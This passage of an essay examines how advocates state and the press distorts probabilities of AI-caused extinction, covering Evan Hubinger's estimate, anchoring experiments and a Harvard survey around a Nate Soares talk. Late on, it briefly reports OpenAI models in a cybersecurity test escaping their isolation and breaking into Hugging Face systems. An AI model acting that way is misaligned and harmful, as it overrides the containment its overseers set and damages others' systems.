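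MIRI's leaders seem to believe their very high estimates even after taking other people's views into account, which would mean that they give the moderates' contrary opinion little weight. They may have good reasons, but a listener would need to hear them, because "I have allowed for the people who disagree, and I'm still at 95%" is a much stronger claim than "the arguments look like 95% to me".

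Even a speaker who wants to keep the two figures separate may not be able to. Several commenters on Aird's post expected them to blend over time. One advised people whose main contribution is their opinions to focus on the evidence and partly ignore what others think, accepting that this would make their beliefs a worse guide for their own decisions. That is difficult for anyone with colleagues. An advocate who has spent years in an office where everybody says 95% may sincerely give that number as an independent impression, and can't know what they would have thought somewhere else.

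## Whether a confident public claim misrepresents expert disagreement

An advocate can state an honest estimate and still leave listeners with a false idea of what other experts think. Suppose ten engineers inspect a dam. One concludes that it will probably fail if the river floods, and the other nine think it will hold. She may be right, but she will mislead people in the valley about her colleagues' views if she says "we think it will fail", or if she says it will fail without saying whose judgement this is. If a newspaper drops the words "if the river floods", readers will think she expects the dam to fail in dry weather too. Even if she says "I think" every time, people who have heard from only one engineer may assume that the other nine agree with her.

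In September 2026, journalists and commentators made several of these mistakes about a three-sentence post by Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic.

### From a post to the headlines

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In a reply reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

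Only the estimate is clearly attributed to anyone. Coxon had been writing about everyone who builds AI, so the "we" who believe AI could kill all humans should refer to them, but the "we" without a plan probably refers to Anthropic. Most AI researchers could agree with the shared belief taken literally, since even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% believes that AI *could* kill everyone. But few readers will take it literally when it appears next to "earnestly" and an exclamation mark.

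Reporters interpreted Hubinger's "we" differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Hubinger "and others at the company" worry about this, which is about as much as the post supports. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, attributed the worry to "the company's staff". The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said "his company believes" AI could kill everyone within a decade, which also attributed Hubinger's personal ten-year timeframe to the company. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the posts as a threat by Anthropic itself. He also wrote that its representatives had "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but none of the posts he quotes contains such a declaration.

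The deadline also changed. Coxon's, the end of the decade, was a little over four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* attributed the longer period to Coxon, inside quotation marks. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) made the opposite change, describing Hubinger and two colleagues as warning about "this decade". Even Shendruk (2026), who criticizes such numbers in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated Hubinger's estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If his minimum of 10% is spread evenly over the ten years, only about four percentage points fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not spread it evenly, but Shendruk's version is a much stronger claim than his.

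Hubinger's warning was also conditional. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about what AI might become if it began to improve itself. A headline such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits that condition, so a reader might think he meant the chatbots they already use.

Public claims could also change the outcome that experts had described. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) cited Paul Christiano, who had written of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is not the same as extinction. According to Axios, Christiano thought that if people lost control permanently, "most people could die". Some of the vagueness came from the researchers. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human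 extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* got this right, telling readers that Hubinger had given "a personal estimate, not a company forecast", and that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower. His words "I personally think" made it easy to report the estimate as his own. If he had also written "many of us at Anthropic" instead of "we", he would have removed most of the remaining doubt about whose belief he was reporting.

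### How many people "we" covers

Several people from the big AI companies backed Coxon, but they used different terms for how common the belief was. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Anna Wang of Anthropic called it "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Marks wrote simply that "AI developers believe" it, and that senior employees were generally more concerned.

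Turner and Wang claim about as much as one person can know. Marks doesn't specify how many AI developers the statement covers. Such a statement can be true of a minority ("mosquitoes carry malaria" is true, though most mosquitoes don't), but a listener is likely to hear something closer to "nearly all AI developers". Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" has the same ambiguity.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that many employees of the leading companies genuinely share Coxon's views, though he wasn't sure they were a majority. Lambert worries about AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Yann LeCun, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded"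 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

Many researchers outside the companies share Hubinger's concern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That is a broader outcome than everyone dying within ten years, so Hubinger is probably still more worried than the typical researcher.

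Zeteo gathered nine people under a headline about experts warning that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know his probabilities "on literal extinction". He thought that AI could go badly in several ways and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all. A reader who saw only the headline would count him as one of nine experts warning of extinction.

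Repetition can also make a view seem more common than it is. Someone who reads Hubinger's sentence in a dozen articles has still encountered only one person's view. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that growing public anger about data centres had made people more receptive. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, but Lichtenberg thinks it can produce "the appearance of far more agreement than may actually exist".

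However, a blunt statement can give people a better idea of expert opinion overall, even if they overestimate how many experts agree with it. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, observed that many people found it hard to accept that AI researchers believe this, although some have been writing about it since the mid-2000s. Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press and express fear in private. A newspaper reader who used to think that nobody serious believed in this danger, and now thinks that everyone at Anthropic does, is still wrong, but probably less wrong than before.

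### Gaffe or marketing

According to Axios, Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and people widely took it as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, wrote that "no public relations team would have signed off on" it. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop".

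The theory that extinction warnings are marketing had defenders on the left and in the business press. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a similar point in Fortune. The unclear "we" makes this theory more tempting, because anyone who thinks Anthropic is speaking will ask what it stands to gain.

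Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left two months before any of his equity vested. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so he can't make that defence. Alexander argues more generally that experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in many cases before there was an industry.

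This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that the speakers described the field accurately. A frightened researcher could sincerely but wrongly believe that nearly all their colleagues are as frightened as they are.

### Numbers without a method

Other critics focused more on Hubinger's 10% than on his "we". Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of accidents. Human extinction has no such record, so she thinks the number gets its authority from the reputation of the person who states it.

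Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that nobody can check a P(doom) estimate. Philip Tetlock tested experts' predictions by having them define an event precisely and set a deadline, and then waiting. Harford writes that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory" if the event is the death of everyone. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

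*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, turned this complaint into advice for governments. They accept that firm evidence of an existential risk might arrive too late to use, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much effort on alien invasions. They argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's, and that policy therefore shouldn't rely on those hunches. Their subtitle describes such forecasting as laundering speculation "through pseudo-quantification".

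Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without anyone treating them as a separate species. An advocate who reported Narayanan and Kapoor as giving a low p(doom) would misrepresent them, since they reject both p(doom) estimates and the picture of AI behind them.

Aryeh Englander, a reader of their essay, replied in the comments on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. That seems right, so the objection to numbers is not an argument for assuming the risk is low.

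Another answer is to show how one arrived at the number. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the ways in which humanity might survive and uses the classification to produce rough estimates of p(doom). To see how such a calculation can work, suppose there are four ways to survive, and that everyone dies only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is

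0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

If each of the four has an 80% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or 41%. A critic can say which of the four figures is wrong, which a bare "10%" doesn't allow. But the four figures are still judgements rather than data, and fairly modest changes in them move the answer from 6% to 41%.

Harford mentions a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. We may learn something about the larger disasters from data on the smaller ones, which people can observe. So far the systems put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

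If these critics are right, their criticism undermines the spread of views as much as it undermines anyone's personal estimate. Shendruk says that combining baseless numbers gives "a single baseless number". Reporting the spread still has the advantage of showing people that nobody is measuring anything, which they can't tell from hearing only "10%". For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% alongside LeCun, who considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

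Hubinger's figure was also less precise than his critics made it sound. He wrote ">10%", which is a minimum and fits an estimate of 11% or 90%. Axios pointed out that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something new, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Stating the number accurately doesn't prevent this misunderstanding, so an advocate also has to explain what kind of estimate it is.

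### The title of a book

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't include "we", "I think" or a percentage. People can object that the title's claim is false or that it hides expert disagreement, and they easily confuse these two objections.

The complaint that the title is false is independent of the complaint that it hides disagreement. If superintelligence really would kill everyone, the title would be true but would still omit that many researchers doubt it. A title such as *We Think Everyone Would Die, but Most of Our Colleagues Disagree* would disclose the disagreement, but would be just as wrong if superintelligence turned out to be harmless. An advocate can answer the complaint about disagreement by adding a few words, but can answer the complaint about truth only with arguments about AI.

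Some people who seem to reject the title don't contradict it. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. That is a reason to think Hubinger's 10% is too high, but it is compatible with the title, which only describes what would happen if somebody built superintelligence. Someone who thinks a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, however, does disagree with the title. An advocate who wants to report how many experts reject the title should count only those who doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone.

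The authors have a reasonable defence against the charge of hiding disagreement. Their names are on the cover, and people expect the title of a polemical book to state its authors' thesis. The book's website also quotes Kokotajlo, who is less certain than they are. The defence is weaker when the title is used as a slogan, because on a placard or in a post it appears without the authors' names or any sign that it is an opinion.

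At least one reader didn't take the book's flat title to mean that the question was settled, but he already knew that very intelligent people disagreed about it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, says he put off reading the book, partly from fear that it would oblige him to act, and then finished it within 24 hours. He found it better than the reviews had suggested and useful for organising his thoughts, but came away "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anyone of a particular position. Someone who first meets the subject through the title doesn't have his knowledge of the disagreement to protect them from being misled.

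### Whether "I think" is enough

Advocates often reply that a person who says "I think" misrepresents nobody, which is true of the sentence itself. Hubinger's estimate began with "I personally think", and those who turned it into what "his company believes" bear most of the blame for the change.

Saying that a view is personal is less effective when the speaker's authority comes from a job. Wang said she was writing in a personal capacity, and Zeteo mocked her for it because her post had opened by naming her current and former employers. The mockery was unfair, since she had to explain how she knew what her peers thought. But naming those employers, which gave people a reason to trust her, also encouraged them to treat her as a representative.

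Prefacing an estimate with "I think" also doesn't tell listeners whether other experts agree. When a doctor says "I think you need an operation", most patients will assume that other doctors would agree. A doctor who knows that most of them wouldn't should tell the patient so, and an advocate whose estimate is far from those of most experts should do the same. How much this matters depends on how unusual the estimate is. A listener who takes Hubinger's "more than 10%" as typical of AI researchers will be somewhat off, but one who takes Yudkowsky's near-certainty as typical will be badly wrong. Someone with Yudkowsky's views should therefore add "and I'm much more pessimistic than most researchers", at least for an audience that doesn't already know.

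### False balance

Mentioning that other experts disagree can also mislead people. Journalists call it false balance when a report presents two sides as equals although the evidence strongly favours one. For years many newspapers paired climate scientists with sceptics in this way, and readers could easily conclude that the causes of global warming were unsettled. An advocate who follows every warning about AI with "but other experts disagree" might likewise make a conclusion supported by decades of argument look like a matter of taste.

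The comparison with climate is limited, because climate scientists have reached a consensus and AI researchers haven't. Reporting that AI researchers disagree about the probability of doom is accurate, but whether the report is balanced depends on the exact claim. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, 72% of researchers said that AI safety research should have a higher priority. A television debate between Hubinger and LeCun about whether there is any danger worth working on would therefore make the skeptical minority look like half the field. Few experts in any survey have said that doom is nearly certain, so a debate on that question between Yudkowsky and one moderate researcher would make Yudkowsky's position look far more common than it is.

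Counting experts can also give bad arguments the same weight as good ones. Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people when they first think about the subject, the next holds the standard replies, and each further layer holds replies to the one below. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments. A survey of eminent scientists that month would have counted him as a sceptic and given his view the same weight as that of someone who had worked through every reply.

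A survey would also record a sceptic such as Lambert as a single low estimate, without his reasons for doubting runaway self-improvement. He thinks that people and organisations slow down the building of new models, and that systems which excel at mathematics and programming remain weak at creativity and intuition.

Reporting why experts disagree, along with the fact that they do, avoids much of the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hall explains that Coxon and Hubinger see such break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe, while others see a faster version of an old computer-security problem. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told him that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that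 better security might be the more attainable place to start. But Dinaburg wouldn't predict the future, and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Hall's readers learn that experts disagree mostly about what to infer from the break-ins about future systems, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as an arbitrary opinion.

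## Whether stated estimates anchor newcomers

People who follow the debate about AI can compare an advocate's estimate with others they have heard, but newcomers often can't and may simply adopt it. Even if an advocate gives an honest estimate of 95%, many followers could end up repeating a similar number without having assessed the evidence.

### Four ways to end up at 80%

Suppose an advocate says in a talk that the chance of doom is 95%, and four people in the audience go home saying 80%. Ana had no estimate of her own, so she started from 95% and came down a bit. Psychologists call this anchoring, which happens when a number people have just heard influences their estimate beyond any evidence it provides. Ben assumed that the speaker knew far more than he did and mostly adopted the speaker's opinion, which is deference. Carla followed the argument and found it convincing. Dev already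 believed 80% and came to the talk for that reason.

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev give the same answer for different reasons. If the speaker had made the same argument but said 20%, Ana and Ben would have given much lower estimates. If the speaker turned out to be an actor, Ben would drop his estimate, but Ana might keep hers because it never depended on who was speaking. Carla would change her mind if she found a hole in the argument. Dev would have said 80% even if he had not attended.

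Only Ana has clearly made a mistake. People learn most of what they know the way Ben did, and he goes wrong only if the speaker is unreliable or if he takes an unusual opinion for the standard one. (If a hundred Bens then repeat the number, though, a listener may count one person's judgement a hundred times.)

### The wheel of fortune

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates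 were 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference carried over.

People also anchor on numbers they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, and both fell far short of the right answer, 40,320.

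Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect when the anchor looks relevant to the question. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, asked students for the length of the Mississippi. The median answer was 300 miles among students first asked whether it was longer or shorter than 70 miles, 1,500 among those first asked to compare it with 2,000 miles, and 800 among those given no anchor. Klein and colleagues replicated the study in 2014. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect even after allowing for publication bias. High and low anchors produced average answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart.

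The wheel of fortune result has held up less well. The same meta-analysis found that the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, or one that people merely happen to see. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. In one failed replication, the experimenters rolled dice in front of the participants, so everyone could see that the number was random.

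None of this does much to reassure an advocate, because an estimate of "95%" from someone who has studied AI for twenty years looks very relevant. That does make anchoring harder to prove, because people should move towards a number that carries real information, and it is difficult to say how much movement is too much.

Knowing about anchoring doesn't protect people much from it. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, the experimenters explained anchoring to the participants and asked them to resist it, but it still appeared in 14 of 18 questions. Readers who learned about the wheel-of-fortune experiment from Yudkowsky's *Anchoring and Adjustment* may therefore still be susceptible.

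### When the number comes from somebody

Langeborg and Eriksson (2016), in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, tested whether a number's source affects how strongly it anchors people, as it might with an advocate's estimate. They found no detectable difference among 144 students in Sweden. The students answered general knowledge questions, guessed how many objects were in a container, and guessed men's ages from photographs. Each time, they first compared the answer with a value that was 30% too high or 30% too low. One group was told that these values were random, another that they came from an expert whose past answers had been close, and a third was told nothing about them.

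The amount of information the students had did seem to matter. Their answers to general knowledge questions averaged 17% too high after a high anchor and 26% too low after a low one. When they judged ages from the photographs, their answers averaged 10% too high and 7% too low. Almost no one new to AI risk has comparable evidence on which to base an estimate.

Other experiments found that the source does matter. *Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) reports four experiments that presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the advice more weight, but the arbitrary anchors still influenced them. *Anchoring in a Social Context* (Reis, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) found that an anchor had less effect when people thought it was another participant's answer than when it had no source. The paper's explanation is that people expect others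 to reason worse than they do, so they stop to correct for it.

These results can be reconciled if people readily discount a number from a fellow participant but not one from an adviser, and see no particular reason to question a number with no source. In that case, "Nate Soares thinks it's 95%" should shift listeners' estimates less than an unattributed "95%" on a placard, at least among listeners who don't regard Soares as an authority. Those who do may defer to him as well as anchor on the number.

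Seeing that a speaker wants a high number may not do much to protect newcomers from anchoring on it. *Anchoring effect* describes a 2001 study by Englich and Mussweiler in which prosecutors' sentencing demands influenced trial judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, varied many of these conditions at once. More extreme anchors had larger effects, and people who thought they knew more about the question were less affected. Both findings support the worry that the extremely high estimates of MIRI's leaders will anchor newcomers, who know the least about AI risk.

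### The Harvard study

The closest thing to a field test was an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

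*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares) compares attendees' answers to anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey, 113 answered the second, and 89 could be matched across both. Those 89 people estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

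That sounds like a bigger change than it was. Attendees chose among seven bands, and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which the paper represents by their midpoints. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. How far they moved depended on how much they had previously heard or read about the subject:

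| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) The fall among the experts comes from just two people, so it may well be chance. The pattern in the rest of the table is much stronger. Confidence also rose most among newcomers. On a five-point scale, it rose by 0.80 among people who knew a little, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience (from 2.72 to 3.02).

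The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event created the difference between them. Field found that the AI experts who knew least about safety were the least worried, but at Harvard familiarity had no clear relationship to people's first answers, probably because everyone there had chosen to attend. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. Selection can explain the audience's high initial answers, but not why the same 89 people gave higher answers by the end.

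The rise could have come from anchoring, deference or persuasion, and all three predict that newcomers would move most. Newcomers know the least, which makes an anchor harder to resist, and they have the most reason to defer to a speaker. The argument is also new to them, whereas the experts had presumably heard it before and made up their minds.

Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. Hütter and Fiedler found that confidence was related to how far people used advice, but not to how far they used arbitrary anchors, which gives this reading some support and makes pure anchoring less likely. But a rise in confidence doesn't distinguish Ben from Carla, because someone who takes an expert's word can also feel surer afterwards.

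The paper doesn't record whether Soares gave a percentage. The title of his book suggests one close to 100%. The newcomers' final estimates were well below that, at a little over 60% if they started near the audience's average.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after a different talk, or after an hour of waiting. Attendees may have felt some pressure to report more worry after hearing a case for it, though anonymity should have reduced this. The 40 people who answered only the first survey might have been less impressed than those who answered both. Attendees rated their prior familiarity only after the event, when the discussion could have changed their idea of what counts as "a great deal". The speaker was also a co-author, so the same result from a team with no stake in the book would be more convincing, though this is no reason to doubt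 the figures.

### Newcomers and founders

The field is not full of people who are almost certain of doom, as it should be by now if newcomers to AI safety generally adopted the founders' estimates. The median estimate among the safety leaders polled in February 2026 was 25%, and even MIRI's researchers have disagreed widely. Seth Herd and Timothy Gowers both took Yudkowsky's case seriously without coming to share his certainty.

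This is good evidence against wholesale deference, but much weaker evidence about anchoring. Most people who saw the wheel stop at 65 didn't answer 65; their median was 45. Similarly, a field that would otherwise have settled on 10% might have reached 25% because its founders said 95%, without anyone appearing to copy them. Safety leaders are also a poor sample of newcomers, because a poll of them would miss people who adopted a very high estimate in their first month, despaired, and left.

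Newcomers' own accounts can help identify deference, since people often know whose opinion they have borrowed, but they are less useful for detecting anchoring, which people seldom notice. The people someone is talking to can also change the number they state without changing what they believe. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* had twice discussed the arrival of transformative AI with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities. The commenter noticed afterwards that the figures they had given were "uncharacteristically low", though they hadn't lowered them on purpose. A newcomer surrounded by people who say 95% might likewise state a higher number without meaning to.

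People with settled views are hard to move in either direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, the organisers gave participants earlier expert estimates where available and offered them money for persuading others. Yet *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 0.38%, and the specialists' was 3%.

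The public's estimates are far less stable. College graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million after they saw the odds of rare events. If the form of a question can move people that far, a confident speaker probably can too. So if advocates anchor people, they probably do it mostly before those people have thought much about the question.

### Estimates from language models

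A newcomer who asks a chatbot for a second opinion will probably get an estimate near 10%, which Kauk found to be typical. The models' answers are also converging, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones, compared with 23 for human AI researchers. A typical model's estimate rose modestly with price, from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end.

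Someone who consults three chatbots will seem to have three opinions that agree, although all three have probably learned from the same published estimates. People may also give a chatbot's estimate as much weight as a person's, since Hütter and Fiedler found that advice had the same influence whether it supposedly came from a person or a computer.

It isn't obvious that people should discount an AI's estimate. Collins notes in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that AI assistance typically improves people's performance in experiments, but that the person and the AI together still tend to do worse than the AI alone. In such cases people would do better to follow the AI more closely. But those experiments used tasks with known answers. Nobody can check how well language models estimate the chance of doom, so we can't tell whether a person who moves from 95% to 10% after asking one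 has become more accurate.

### Whether the spread is an anchor too

An advocate who reports the field's spread of views still gives people numbers that could anchor them. The best evidence on how such numbers affect people comes from polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts and gave a second estimate. The estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

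In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. The worst-performing argument was that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. A commenter guessed that people had started with numbers higher than they believed and then moved towards the 5%.

If people lowered their estimates because they learned the experts' figure, that may not have been a bias. Someone who says 24% off the top of their head and then learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. The drop is still awkward for advocates who expect expert opinion to frighten people, though "5%" is a much milder message than Herd's suggestion that some experts say 99% and others 1%.

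The same figure can also move people's estimates in opposite directions. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Learning that the typical researcher says 5% would presumably worry someone whose estimate was 1% and reassure someone whose estimate was 15%.

Even the options on a survey form can work like a spread of views. In the AI Impacts polls, people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, thought this was because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The Harvard form had seven options, only one of them below 5%. The middle option was 40–60%, and the median attendee's initial estimate fell in that range.

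If newcomers are going to start from some number, there is a case for making it the field's. On 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger argued that disagreement in policy debates is much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. He drew a comparison with inflation, for which the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected expectations since the 1960s. A reference set at least records what many informed people think, whereas a newcomer could hear any advocate first. The comparison is limited, because inflation forecasters soon find out how accurate they were.

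### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people the same argument with and without an advocate's estimate. An experiment that did so would be fairly simple. Researchers would recruit members of the public without mentioning AI, so that interest in the subject didn't decide who took part, and assign them at random to one of four versions of a talk:

- the argument with no numbers
- the argument and the advocate's own estimate, such as 95% if anyone builds superintelligence
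- the argument and the spread of estimates in a named survey that used the same condition
- the argument, the advocate's estimate and the spread

Suppose the average estimate afterwards was 30% among people who heard only the argument, 45% among those who also heard the advocate's number, 20% among those who also heard the field's spread, and 32% among those who heard all three. The advocate's number would have raised estimates by 15 points and the spread would have lowered them by 10, while hearing both would have changed them little. If the last figure were 44% instead, the spread would have done almost nothing to offset the advocate's number.

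These four groups can't distinguish anchoring from deference, because both would raise the estimates of people who heard 95%. A fifth group could hear the argument, learn that a computer had picked the number 95% at random, and then say whether the risk is above or below it. If the random 95% had little effect on estimates and the advocate's 95% had a large one, deference would be the better explanation.

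The researchers would also need a group that heard no argument about doom, because without one they could easily mistake noise in the estimates for persuasion. AI Impacts included a control text that argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, and their estimates changed after reading it much as they did after the real arguments.

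A test of whether stated estimates anchor newcomers would have to give every group the same objections, since these may affect people's estimates more than any number they hear. In AI Impacts' first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. At Harvard, people heard objections and their estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

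The researchers would do better to ask for estimates only after the talk, in a blank box. People who have already written down a number may anchor on it, and random assignment makes a "before" figure unnecessary. The researchers could also ask participants how many AI researchers would agree with the speaker, to test whether a personal estimate misleads people about the field. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

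The main cost would be the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their estimates. If σ is 25 points, a difference of 5 points requires about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 for the four versions of the talk. A difference of 1.3 points would require about 5,800 per group. AI Impacts had roughly 45 people for each text in its main round. Comparing each person's two answers made that number go further, but it was probably still too few to rank the arguments reliably.

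## Whether confident estimates cost credibility

An advocate who gives a 95% chance of doom may fail to persuade listeners and also lose their trust. Seth Herd warned a MIRI employee in December 2024 that MIRI would damage its credibility by emphasising near-certainty, which he thought sounds crazy and takes a long argument to defend. He also feared that because MIRI is one of the most visible organisations asking for caution about AI, people who dismiss it may dismiss everyone else who asks for caution. Psychologists have done many experiments on how confidence affects a speaker's own reputation, but far fewer on whether one speaker can harm another's.

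### Confident witnesses

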